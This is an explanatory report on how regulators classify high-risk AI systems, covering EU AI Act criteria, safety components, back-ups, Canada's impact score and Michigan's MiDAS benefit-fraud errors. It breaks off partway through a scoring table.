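# Risk criteria for high-risk AI systems: effects on people, conditions of use, back-up and error detection

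## What a risk criterion is and what makes a requirement testable

A risk criterion is a factor that helps a regulator judge how much harm an AI system could do. Governments use these criteria to sort systems into classes, and they place the heaviest duties short of a ban on the class they call high-risk (South Korea and the US government say "high-impact"). One such scheme is the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. Under the Act, a spam filter is subject to few duties or none, while software that assesses welfare claims or scores people for credit falls under strict rules, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

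Most criteria concern what an error does to people, where the system runs, or what happens after it fails. Some are easy to turn into duties that an engineer can test. Others depend on judgement, so the provider (who develops the system or markets it under its own name) and the deployer (who uses it) can argue indefinitely about compliance.

### Risk and its factors

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It doesn't specify how to combine them, but engineers often multiply them. Suppose one fault in an emergency-call system affects one call in 10,000 and delays the answer by an hour, while another affects one call in 100 and delays it by 36 seconds. Multiplying gives an average delay of 0.36 seconds per call for both faults. Few people would consider them equally serious,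 because an hour's delay is far more likely to kill someone.

Harm to rights is even harder to quantify. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research piece with Carnegie Mellon University as a partner, treats this as a central puzzle of the Act: "risk" implies quantities, but the Act also applies the word to fundamental rights, which call for qualitative judgement.

Regulators therefore break risk down into factors that people can look up or estimate. A negotiating text that Digital Policy Alert reproduces would have defined a "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group. The adopted Act has no such definition, but Article 7 lists criteria that the European Commission, the EU's executive, must weigh before it adds a use to the Act's high-risk list.

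Several of these criteria concern the people affected. The Commission must consider how intense the harm could be and whether it could reach many people or fall mainly on one group. It must also consider whether those people are vulnerable, meaning in a weak position relative to the deployer because of age, status, knowledge or economic circumstances. Finally, it must consider whether they can reasonably opt out of the outcome and whether EU law gives them an effective way to contest it, not counting claims for damages.

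Another factor is reversibility, the degree to which somebody can correct or undo an outcome. *Article 7* does not allow any outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights to count as easily reversible. Since the article deals only with damage of those kinds, reversibility can hardly ever count in a system's favour. By contrast, *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights*, a set of proposals from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), treats a harm that is easy to identify and reverse as a reason to lower the risk level. Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert body that advised the federal government, listed reversibility as an influence on probability rather than severity. That makes some sense, because a wrong decision that a clerk undoes the same afternoon may never cause harm.

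### One system, three groups of factors

Some AI systems rank emergency calls. A recorded voice asks each person waiting on 112, Europe's emergency number, what has happened. The software converts the answer to text, estimates its urgency and moves life-threatening cases to the front of the queue for a human call-taker. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), describes exponential growth of AI in emergency call centres. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives a system that flags life-threatening calls in a queue as an example of high-risk AI, even where the call-taker still makes the decision. Software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not in the high-risk class, because it does not evaluate or classify anything.

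The effects on individuals are severe, and irreversible if a patient dies. A city's whole population depends on the line, and callers have no other service to turn to. Callers may be children, or may have slurred speech from the stroke they are trying to report. A caller whom the software has moved down the queue will probably never learn of it, so few callers could contest their ranking in practice.

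The same software can pose different risks in different environments. On a quiet night with two calls waiting, staff answer both within seconds and a wrong ranking does almost no harm. During a storm, with 200 calls waiting and wind noise on every line, the speech recogniser makes more errors and each error does more harm. *Article 7* covers this by directing the Commission to consider the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions and sales material. The Data Ethics Commission wanted regulators to go further and assess the whole "sociotechnical system", including the people who build and run it. It added that risk may depend on whether the operator is the state or a private company, and on the company's market power.

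The remaining factors concern the handling of failure, and they need more careful definition because everyday speech runs them together.

Redundancy is a second means of doing a task, so that one failure does not stop or corrupt it. In the call centre, a nurse could also listen to the waiting callers' answers and rank the callers. A second ranking program that reads the same transcript would be a much weaker back-up, because one bad transcript would cause errors in both programs. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is the main reason why adding a second system seldom doubles safety.

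A safe state is a condition in which a failed system does no further harm. For many machines, this means stopping. An emergency line cannot safely stop, because calls keep coming, so the closest it can get is people answering calls in order of arrival. Capability control on error means restricting what a system can do once someone or something detects an error, by stopping it, reducing its functions or handing over to a person. For example, the call centre might let the software keep displaying transcripts but stop it from reordering the queue.

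All of this depends on error detection, which means noticing that an output or state is wrong in time to act on it. A review that finds the misranked heart attack a month later may improve the software, but it does not count as error detection here because it comes too late to help the patient. Remediation means correcting a failure and repairing its effects on the people harmed. In this case it would include fixing the software and ringing back every caller whom it ranked too low. Remediation requires somebody to act, whereas reversibility means only that the outcome could be undone.

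### Three jobs for one factor

A regulatory scheme can use a factor in three ways. It can use the factor as a classification criterion, to place a system in a class. It can use it to raise or lower the system's score on a scale. Or it can make the factor a requirement, a duty that applies once the system is in the class.

The effect of human control over the ranking depends on what the criterion is used for. Under *Article 7*, the Commission weighs whether a person can override a system when it considers a new entry for the high-risk list. If a system's use is already on the list, human involvement does not change the classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. The firm notes that human oversight is then a duty under Article 14 of the Act. The call-ranking system therefore remains high-risk even with a call-taker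 involved, and its provider must design it so that the call-taker can oversee it.

ECNL's 2021 proposal would make human control part of a risk score. The score has five levels from low to high, and strong oversight, a fallback plan and the ability to disable the system are among the features that affect the level. The proposal leaves open how much each factor should weigh, what scale assessors should use, and who has the authority and data to make the assessment. The weights can change which of two systems is rated riskier. ECNL's illustration counts motive once, intended user three times and matching threshold (the cut-off for declaring a match) twice. If, in an invented example, system A scored 3, 0 and 3 on those factors and system B scored 0, 3 and 1, A would be riskier by 6 points to 4 without weights, but B would be riskier by 11 to 9 with them.

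Each role also gives the provider a different incentive. If a back-up keeps a system out of the high-risk class, the provider may be able to avoid the high-risk duties, including any duty to show that the back-up works, just by promising one. In a score, a good back-up can offset an unrelated factor, such as the vulnerability of the callers. Only a requirement makes a back-up mandatory regardless of the other factors.

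### Risk before and after safeguards

Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 life-threatening calls a year pass through the queue and the software ranks 5% of them too low. The inherent risk is 100 dangerous delays a year. If call-takers who watch the transcripts catch 80 in time, the residual risk is 20 delays, or 1% of the life-threatening calls. But if they are busy and have got used to the software being right, they may catch only half, which would raise the residual risk to 50 delays even though the software hasn't changed.

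A fair argument for classifying systems by inherent risk is that anybody can estimate a low residual risk on paper by assuming that the safeguards work, and at the time of classification there may be no evidence either way. The argument against is that some safeguards are part of the design, and a scheme that ignores them gives nobody a reason to build them. *Article 7* combines the two approaches by directing the Commission to weigh the raw extent of the harm alongside the possibility of human override and existing legal protections, which reduce risk. After classification, the Act requires providers to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, but it gives no figure for "acceptable".

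### From "resilient" to a test

A testable requirement specifies a property, a way to measure it, the conditions of the measurement and a threshold. If any of these is missing, two honest testers can examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

"The system shall be resilient" names a property, and only loosely, since it does not say what the system must withstand or what must survive. For the emergency-call system, a testable version might read:

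> When testers cut off the speech recogniser with 200 calls waiting, the system shall put all calls back in order of arrival within 10 seconds, without losing any. It shall do so in each of 300 trials, which shall use recordings from the centre's busiest night as input and an external clock for timing.

| Part | What the new version adds |
|---|---|
| Property | Return to order of arrival after loss of the speech recogniser, with no call lost |
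| Measurement | Testers cut the connection and time the recovery with a clock outside the system |
| Conditions | 200 waiting calls, audio from the busiest night |
| Threshold | 10 seconds, in 300 trials out of 300 |

If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate under the test conditions is below roughly 3/*n*. For 300 trials, that is 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

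Most of the additions are decisions that engineering alone cannot settle. Somebody had to judge that order of arrival is a tolerable safe state and that callers can bear ten seconds of confusion. Somebody also chose to test for one failure out of many. A recogniser that keeps running but turns "he's not breathing" into "he's now breathing" would pass this test every time. Catching that takes a separate requirement on error detection. It could, for example, require the system's checks to flag at least 990 of 1,000 wrong transcripts of life-threatening calls within 15 seconds when testers feed them in.

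Factors that describe people are harder to turn into testable requirements. Vulnerability can be partly tested. A tester can compare how often the software ranks urgent calls too low for fluent speakers and for people with a strong accent, and a rule can limit the difference. Callers' inability to opt out is a good classification criterion because it is a plain fact about emergency lines. It would be useless as a requirement on the software, because no change to the software could give callers another number to ring.

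### Where the approach came from

The German federal government's Data Ethics Commission proposed a pyramid of five levels of "criticality", its word for a system's potential for harm, in its 2019 opinion. Level 1, with negligible potential, would need no special measures. Level 2 would require operators to publish a risk assessment, and Level 3 might require a licence before use. Level 4 could bring "always-on" supervision through a live interface between the system and the regulator, and Level 5 would mean a complete or partial ban. The commission wanted an EU regulation built on this idea. It did not define the boundary between "some" potential for harm (Level 2) and "regular or significant" potential (Level 3), and left legislators to develop an assessment scheme based on criteria.

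The European Commission's White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, divided applications more simply into high-risk and all others. An application would generally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and its particular use was also likely to create them. A hospital's appointment software would meet the first condition but not the second. Some uses, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, would count as high-risk in any sector. The think tank cep welcomed the limit to high-risk applications but found the definition too imprecise for legal certainty, because the Commission had not made clear when a risk is "significant". When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it attached a list of specific high-risk uses.

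## The EU AI Act: which systems count as high risk

An AI system can count as high risk under the EU AI Act in two ways, both set out in Article 6. Article 6(1) covers AI in goods whose safety the EU already regulates, such as lifts, toys and gas boilers. Article 6(2) covers the uses of AI listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. Neither provision requires anyone to quantify the probability or severity of harm from the particular system.

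The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret the article in detail, with dozens of examples. The Commission acknowledges that they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the Act, including its definition of a safety component, so the draft quotes some wording that is now out of date.

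### The product route

Annex I lists EU product laws rather than products. A provider has to work through three questions:

1. Does one of those laws cover the product? They include the laws on lifts, toys, medical devices, pressure equipment, cars and appliances that burn gas.
2. Is the AI system a safety component of the product, or a product in its own right?
3. Does the law require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before it goes on sale?

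A system counts as high risk by this route only if the answer to all three questions is yes. For an AI that recommends songs in a connected toy, the answer to the second question is no, because nobody gets hurt if it picks the wrong song. The route also covers AI that is added later through a software update or runs as a remote service.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an independent body if it follows harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. The European Commission considers the AI high-risk even when the manufacturer does so, because the choice of procedure does not make the product safer. The July amendment confirms that manufacturers may continue to use this option.

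Most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since July, machinery. Each sector's own law is to impose them on manufacturers.

### The list route

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Within each area, only the listed uses count as high risk. University software that evaluates applications is listed, but a chatbot that explains the admission requirements is not. A passport gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport's chip is not high risk, but it becomes high risk if it also compares the face with a criminal database.

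Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This gives the provider a good deal of control, which the European Commission tries to limit. A tool marketed for almost any task counts as high-risk unless the provider's documents consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into modules that look harmless, because the Commission treats modules that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system. It applies the same approach to AI agents that work together.

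### The exceptions, and why profiling cancels them

A system on the list can still stay out of the class under Article 6(3) if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade that each family has applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished. Flagging contradictions in a finished report qualifies, but proposing a substantially different decision does not.
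- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. An example is a quality check on benefit decisions that officials have already made.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that a benefits official will need.

All four exemptions are for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission does not exempt software that evaluates the material it processes. A tool that files visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but one that scores them or labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot. For the same reason, software that ranks emergency calls would not count as a narrow procedural tool.

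Once a system meets a condition, nobody has to show separately that its risk is low. This saves work, but a system that meets a condition can still pose a risk. For example, marking duplicate attachments in a visa file is a narrow procedural task, but if the software wrongly marks the one document that supports the application as a duplicate, an official may never open it.

A tester could measure influence directly by giving the same 500 files to two groups of officials, only one of which sees the software's output, and comparing their decisions. The draft has no such test and relies instead on a description of the task, which is quicker to check but gives little evidence of how officials behave in practice.

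None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as work performance, health, finances or likely behaviour. The exceptions are for systems where someone else does the judging, but a profile is already a judgement, and it can influence a decision even when the software's formal task looks minor.

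The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. That function alone could fit the pattern-detection exception, but the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the exception does not apply. Customs software that assesses a shipment's risk from its route, contents and payment method does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

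The boundary of profiling is less clear than those examples suggest. Under the draft, sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, but software that assigns children to public schools based on their home address, siblings and similar details does profile them. A provider could reasonably ask what the school software evaluates about a child that sorting by age does not.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must write down their reasoning before the system goes on the market, and register the system in an EU database. The July amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties. National authorities can demand the written assessment, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

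### Changing the list

The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it. Under Article 7, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

Article 7(2) contains eleven factors for these decisions. People could measure something about most of them.

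| Group | Factor | What somebody could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals | Harm already caused, or documented concerns | Incidents and complaints per 100,000 decisions |
| | Intensity and reach of possible harm | People affected, and gaps in error rates between groups; intensity takes judgement |
| | Dependence on the outcome | Whether an alternative exists and how many people manage to use it |
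| | Vulnerability or imbalance of power | Age and income of the people affected; power only indirectly |
| | Benefits of the system | Improvement on the previous method, such as accidents avoided |
| Conditions of use | Intended purpose | Nothing; a reader checks the provider's documents |
| | Extent of use | Number of deployers and of decisions a year |
| | Nature and amount of data | Volume, and whether it includes sensitive data such as health records |
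| Override, correction and redress | Autonomy, and the possibility of human override | Share of deliberately planted errors that staff catch and reverse in time |
| | Ease of correction or reversal | Time and cost of undoing an outcome |
| | Redress and prevention under existing EU law | Time to a remedy, and share of justified complaints that succeed |

The measurements would still not be enough to decide a case, because the article sets no weights and no common scale. Suppose the Commission compares a new tutoring system that steers two million pupils towards easier or harder material with a listed system that watches 50,000 students for cheating in exams. The tutoring system affects forty times as many people, but a false accusation of cheating can end a student's degree. Officials could use the same data to argue either that the tutoring system's risk is "at least as great" as the listed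 system's or that it is not.

The factors are better read as a checklist for the Commission, and they impose no duties on providers. A company whose staff catch 99% of planted errors cannot use that figure to remove its credit-scoring system from the high-risk list.

### What makes a part a safety component

On the product route, the hardest question is usually whether the AI is a safety component. Under Article 3(14), it is one if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

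Under the purpose test, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function. The July amendment defines this as having the intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to the health and safety of persons or property. A camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area clearly meets this test, as does an AI system that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown. Because the provider sets the intended purpose, the main evidence is in the provider's manuals and sales material.

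Under the failure test, a component qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property, whatever the provider intended it to do. The European Commission gives the example of an AI that times the closing of lift doors. The provider may only want the lift to run efficiently, but a malfunction can injure a passenger. Failure includes wrong outputs, late responses and a gradual decline in performance, as well as a complete stop. The danger must be more than theoretical. The draft names system architecture and "failure modes and effects" as the key evidence, meaning how the parts connect, how each can fail and what happens as a result.

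The amendment then added three paragraphs to Article 6:

- *Article 6(1a)* excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as assisting users, improving performance, convenience or quality control.
- *Article 6(1b)* overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- *Article 6(1c)* concerns the third-party assessment. If a product needs one solely because of other risks, such as interference with radio signals that harms nobody, it does not meet the condition.

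Together, Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) prevent a provider from avoiding the high-risk classification by calling a dangerous component a convenience feature. They change less than they seem to, because the Commission had already reached much the same result in its draft, using the old definition.

Article 3(14) covers danger to "persons or property", while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, so it is unclear how the Act treats systems that endanger only property. For example, the failure of an AI system that makes a boiler more efficient could ruin the boiler and flood an empty cellar, but could not hurt anyone. The system passes the failure test in Article 3(14). If its only use is to improve performance, Article 6(1a) appears to exclude it, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly reverse that exclusion. The recital on the new definition refers to both persons and property, which suggests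 that Article 6(1b) may omit property by accident.

### The gas burner and the heating schedule

The European Commission illustrates the failure test with two kinds of AI that both save energy in the home.

An AI system that tunes the combustion in a gas appliance is meant to improve efficiency, so it fails the purpose test. But a burner that gets too little air produces carbon monoxide, which can kill. If the appliance's design allows a fault in the AI to cause this, or a fire or explosion, the AI is a safety component. Article 6(1b) now gives the same result. If the appliance also needs a third-party assessment, as gas appliances generally do, the AI is high-risk.

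The other AI learns when a household is at home and schedules the heating to match. Its purpose is also efficiency, but when it fails, the occupants get a cold living room or a larger bill, so it meets neither test.

The failure test is needed because the purpose test alone would leave both systems outside the class, even though one of them can poison a family.

The Commission does, however, count a smart thermostat as a safety component if its failure may go beyond discomfort and endanger health. A cold living room is uncomfortable for a healthy adult in October, but it may be fatal for a frail person living alone in a Finnish January. A footnote adds that the answer depends on the product's design and foreseeable conditions of use, particularly for children and vulnerable users. The same scheduling software could therefore be high-risk in sheltered housing, if the other conditions are met,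 but not in a family house.

### Would a gas cut-off change the answer?

Neither the definition of a safety component nor Article 6 mentions back-ups, such as a separate valve that shuts off the gas when combustion becomes dangerous, whatever the AI is doing. The eleven factors in Article 7(2) do not include redundancy either; the closest are human override and the technical means of correcting an outcome.

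There is a good argument that the valve takes the combustion AI out of the high-risk class. The Commission's example applies only if the product's design lets an AI failure lead to carbon monoxide, fire or explosion. With a reliable valve, an AI failure leaves the house cold, much as a scheduling fault does. If system architecture is key evidence, the valve should also count, because it is the part that makes the system safe. Finally, Article 6(1b) covers failures that "would" endanger people, which is a stricter test than "could".

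The opposing argument is that the text refers to the failure of the component, not to the failure of every safeguard around it. The Commission also describes endangerment as an increase in hazard. When the AI fails, the household goes from two layers of protection to one, the valve, which can also fail. The hazard has therefore arguably increased even if the valve then works.

How much the valve helps depends on what it can detect and what it shares with the AI. The cut-off would have to sense carbon monoxide or poor combustion, because a burner starved of air can make carbon monoxide with its flame still lit. Many gas appliances have a device that closes the valve when the flame goes out, but that would not help here.

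The cut-off also needs its own sensor. In an invented example, the AI in 1,000 of a million boilers sets a dangerous mixture each year, and the cut-off fails to act 1% of the time. If the two kinds of failure are independent, ten boilers a year become dangerous. But if faults in a sensor shared with the cut-off cause 100 of the 1,000 AI failures, the cut-off misses all of those and 1% of the other 900, so 109 boilers become dangerous. A simple block diagram would show a back-up in both designs, so it would not reveal this common-cause failure.

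The better reading is probably that a cut-off can take the AI out of the high-risk class, but only if the manufacturer shows that it works against every dangerous failure the AI can cause and does not depend on the AI's sensors, power or software. Even then, ten boilers in a million remain, and neither the Act nor the draft sets an acceptable number, so a manufacturer could test the cut-off thoroughly and still not know whether its AI counts as high risk.

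Leaving the high-risk class would matter less here than it might elsewhere. The boiler would still have to comply with the EU's gas appliance law, so an independent body would normally examine the cut-off. But the manufacturer would not have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on training data, human oversight and robustness (Article 15).

Annex III covers AI safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission says that people deciding whether an AI is a safety component in one of these areas should consider whether a redundant or back-up system could prevent the harm. It gives the example of an AI that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance. This AI is not a safety component because it does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems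 continue to work independently.

This helps the boiler manufacturer somewhat, because the Act uses one definition of "safety component" throughout. But the advice appears only in the part on infrastructure, and a strict reader could infer that the Commission deliberately left it out of the part on products.

The infrastructure examples are not wholly consistent, either. An AI system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges counts as high risk, although the Commission describes it as an additional safeguard that the operator does not need for managing the bridge. Predictive maintenance for roads does not count as high risk, partly because it is only one of several precautions.

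Electricity raises a similar difficulty. The Commission excludes an AI that forecasts grid imbalances because it sees no direct link between the system and potential harm, though it accepts that errors could affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply. But a power cut can endanger somebody on a home ventilator, and Article 6(1b), which became law after the draft appeared, applies to the whole Act. The Commission may have to reconsider the exclusion.

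Final guidelines could clear up much of this. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission was due to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but even the draft came out after that date. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so it is still unclear whether a cut-off takes a gas appliance's AI out of the high-risk class.

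### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. The July amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. According to the European Parliament, only one harmonised standard for the high-risk duties, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

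Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one boiler with a combustion AI in July 2028 can go on selling identical boilers after August without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

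### Objections to the scheme

Critics disagree about what is wrong with this way of sorting systems. Claudio Novelli and co-authors argue in *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023) that sorting systems by broad field of application can overstate or understate their risk. The Act's list, for example, puts an AI that scores people for a €300 loan to buy a washing machine in the same class as one that scores them for a mortgage. Novelli and co-authors would instead assess specific scenarios, using a model from climate science in which risk depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how people respond.

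Supporters of a list usually argue that a company can read it before building anything. A scenario assessment takes time, and two assessors may disagree. The Commission also points to the Article 6(3) exceptions, which it says ensure proportionality case by case. This is only partly convincing, because the exceptions depend on the kind of task and not on the amount of harm. A system that scores applicants for a washing-machine loan remains high-risk because scoring a borrower is profiling, which the exceptions don't cover. A list makes classification more predictable but puts some systems in the wrong category, which does more damage if the Commission is slow to correct it.

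ECNL, the civil society group that proposed a risk score in 2021, and ALLAI, a Dutch responsible AI organisation, raise a different objection: rights should not be weighed as risks at all. On this view, a person wrongly refused asylum has suffered a violation even if the system is accurate for most applicants or saves the ministry money.

The Act does contain some protection against this kind of trade. It bans certain practices outright, and a place in the high-risk class does not make a use lawful: data protection and equality law still apply. Yet Article 7 directs the Commission to consider a system's benefits to society alongside its harm to individuals. When the Commission decides what belongs on the list, it can therefore weigh a right against a benefit, and the objection holds there. It is weaker as an argument against having a high-risk class, because regulators with limited staff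 have to decide somehow which systems to examine first. (ECNL's own score weighs such things too.)

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued in *Ex Machina* (2022) that the high-risk class in the original proposal was too wide. Lawmakers have since narrowed it through the Article 6(3) exceptions in the adopted Act and the 2026 amendment's exclusions for convenience features and radio interference. For critical infrastructure, the Commission's draft would narrow it further, to operators that a government has formally identified as critical. Under that reading, identical pressure sensors in similar pipes could be high-risk for one water utility but not for its neighbour, even if a burst would injure as many people in either place.

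## Canada's impact score, applied to a benefit-fraud system

The EU AI Act leaves it unclear whether a back-up can take a system out of the high-risk class. Canada's federal government has a numerical rule for a similar question, which lets a department take 15% off its system's risk score if it reports enough safeguards.

The rule is part of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that departments must complete under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive took effect in April 2019 and covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Administrative decisions are those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether a person gets a benefit or may enter the country. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) confirms that the directive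 covers simple software as well as AI. This matters for fraud detection, much of which consists of rules that people wrote.

### How the score works

A department fills in the questionnaire when it starts to design a system and again before the system goes into use, and it publishes the second result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The maximum is 55 points for questions on data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. A system's total is its raw impact score.

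The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the impact questions. Officials rate the decision's possible effects on people's rights and freedoms, health and well-being, and economic interests, each on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Duration ranges from brief to perpetual, and reversibility from reversible to irreversible. These factors resemble those in Article 7(2) of the AI Act, but the Canadian tool assigns points to each answer.

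Another 41 questions on consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy produce a separate mitigation score of up to 77 points. If this score is at least 80% of the maximum, or 61.6 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. A lower score has no effect, so a department with 61 points gets no deduction.

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

| Level | Impact | Score |
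|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

The deduction lowers a system's level only when the raw score is a little above a boundary, and never by more than one level. A raw score of 55% falls to about 47%, which takes the system from Level III to Level II, but a raw score of 65% falls to about 55%, which is still Level III.

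Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67 and qualify for the deduction.

Officials who do not know an answer should also choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit. But it has the wrong effect for questions about risks, because a department that has never looked into a possible harm can score lower than one that looked and found it.

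### What each level requires

The duties that apply at every level include testing the system, monitoring its outcomes, consulting lawyers and giving people a way to challenge a decision, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The table shows the main duties that increase with the level, as they stood in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft that accompanied the latest review. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government* page, and the final text may differ from the draft in detail.

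| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Training | How to use and explain the system | Same as Level I | Adds technical content, and staff repeat it | Same as Level III |
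| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The step from Level II to Level III matters most to the people affected, because above it software cannot make the final decision.

The draft also strengthened error detection and remediation at all levels. Departments would test for accuracy as well as bias, and would record complaints, unexpected impacts and each time staff overrode the system. They would have to use these records to find and correct problems. Ways to challenge a decision would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". The draft set no numerical standards for these duties, so a department that took two years to answer complaints could argue that this was timely.

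Whether departments must still have a back-up under the directive is less certain. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force from 2023, required recovery strategies and business continuity plans at the higher levels in case the system became unavailable. In late 2024 the Secretariat proposed a draft without this duty because the government's general security policy already covered it. The duty may still be in the current directive, because the section numbers cited on the current tool page imply that the part that used to contain it has one more paragraph than in the draft. That paragraph could be the old duty or something new. Departments remain subject to the security policy in either case.

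The questionnaire still includes a question on whether a "non-automated alternative" exists in case the system is down for an extended period. Both this question and the continuity duty deal with systems that stop working, not with systems that keep running and make errors, as Michigan's did.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to manage unemployment benefits and find fraud. The software compared what claimants had reported with records from employers and other sources. Agency staff had previously investigated any discrepancies, but MiDAS could make a finding of fraud without anybody looking at the case.

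A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' account as true for its ruling. One source of false discrepancies was income spreading, in which the software divided a person's earnings for a quarter evenly across its weeks. For example, a person might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven. Income spreading would assign $500 to each of the 13 weeks, so an honest claimant would appear to have hidden $500 in each week of unemployment.

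The system then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, with a question on whether they had intentionally given false information. Someone who did not reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. Many of the notices went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits.

Fraud requires intent, so an honest mistake on a form can leave a claimant owing money but does not justify a penalty. Michigan's penalty could be four times the overpayment. At the state's maximum benefit of $362 a week, the claimant in the example would have to repay $2,534 and could owe a further $10,136, plus interest. The agency could collect by taking wages and tax refunds.

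Claimants and their lawyers did much to bring the errors to light. Several claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings that August. In December 2016 it reported that 93% of a first batch of 22,427 automatic findings were wrong. Its full review, which it completed in 2017, covered more cases:

- The system alone had made 40,195 findings, of which 85% were wrong.
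- Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong.

Together these come to roughly 44,000 false findings. The comparison suggests that human involvement helped, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. It also shows that "some part" guarantees little, because people who check software's output often accept its mistakes.

Redress was slow. The agency settled the federal case in early 2017 and said later that year that it would refund about $21 million. The refunds did not compensate people for going bankrupt or losing their homes in the meantime. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave the settlement final approval in early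 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

### Scoring a system like MiDAS

The Canadian directive never applied to Michigan. But unemployment insurance is a federal programme in Canada, so a similar system there would need an impact score.

The secretariat's tool page gives the maximum for each area but not the points for each answer, so the points below are illustrative. They assume that answers on a four-step scale score 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. Eight questions in the impact area use this scale. The table compares the answers MiDAS's history supports with those an optimistic agency might have given before launch.

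| Question | Answer in hindsight | Optimistic answer | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights and freedoms | High (3) | Moderate (2) | Agency's judgement |
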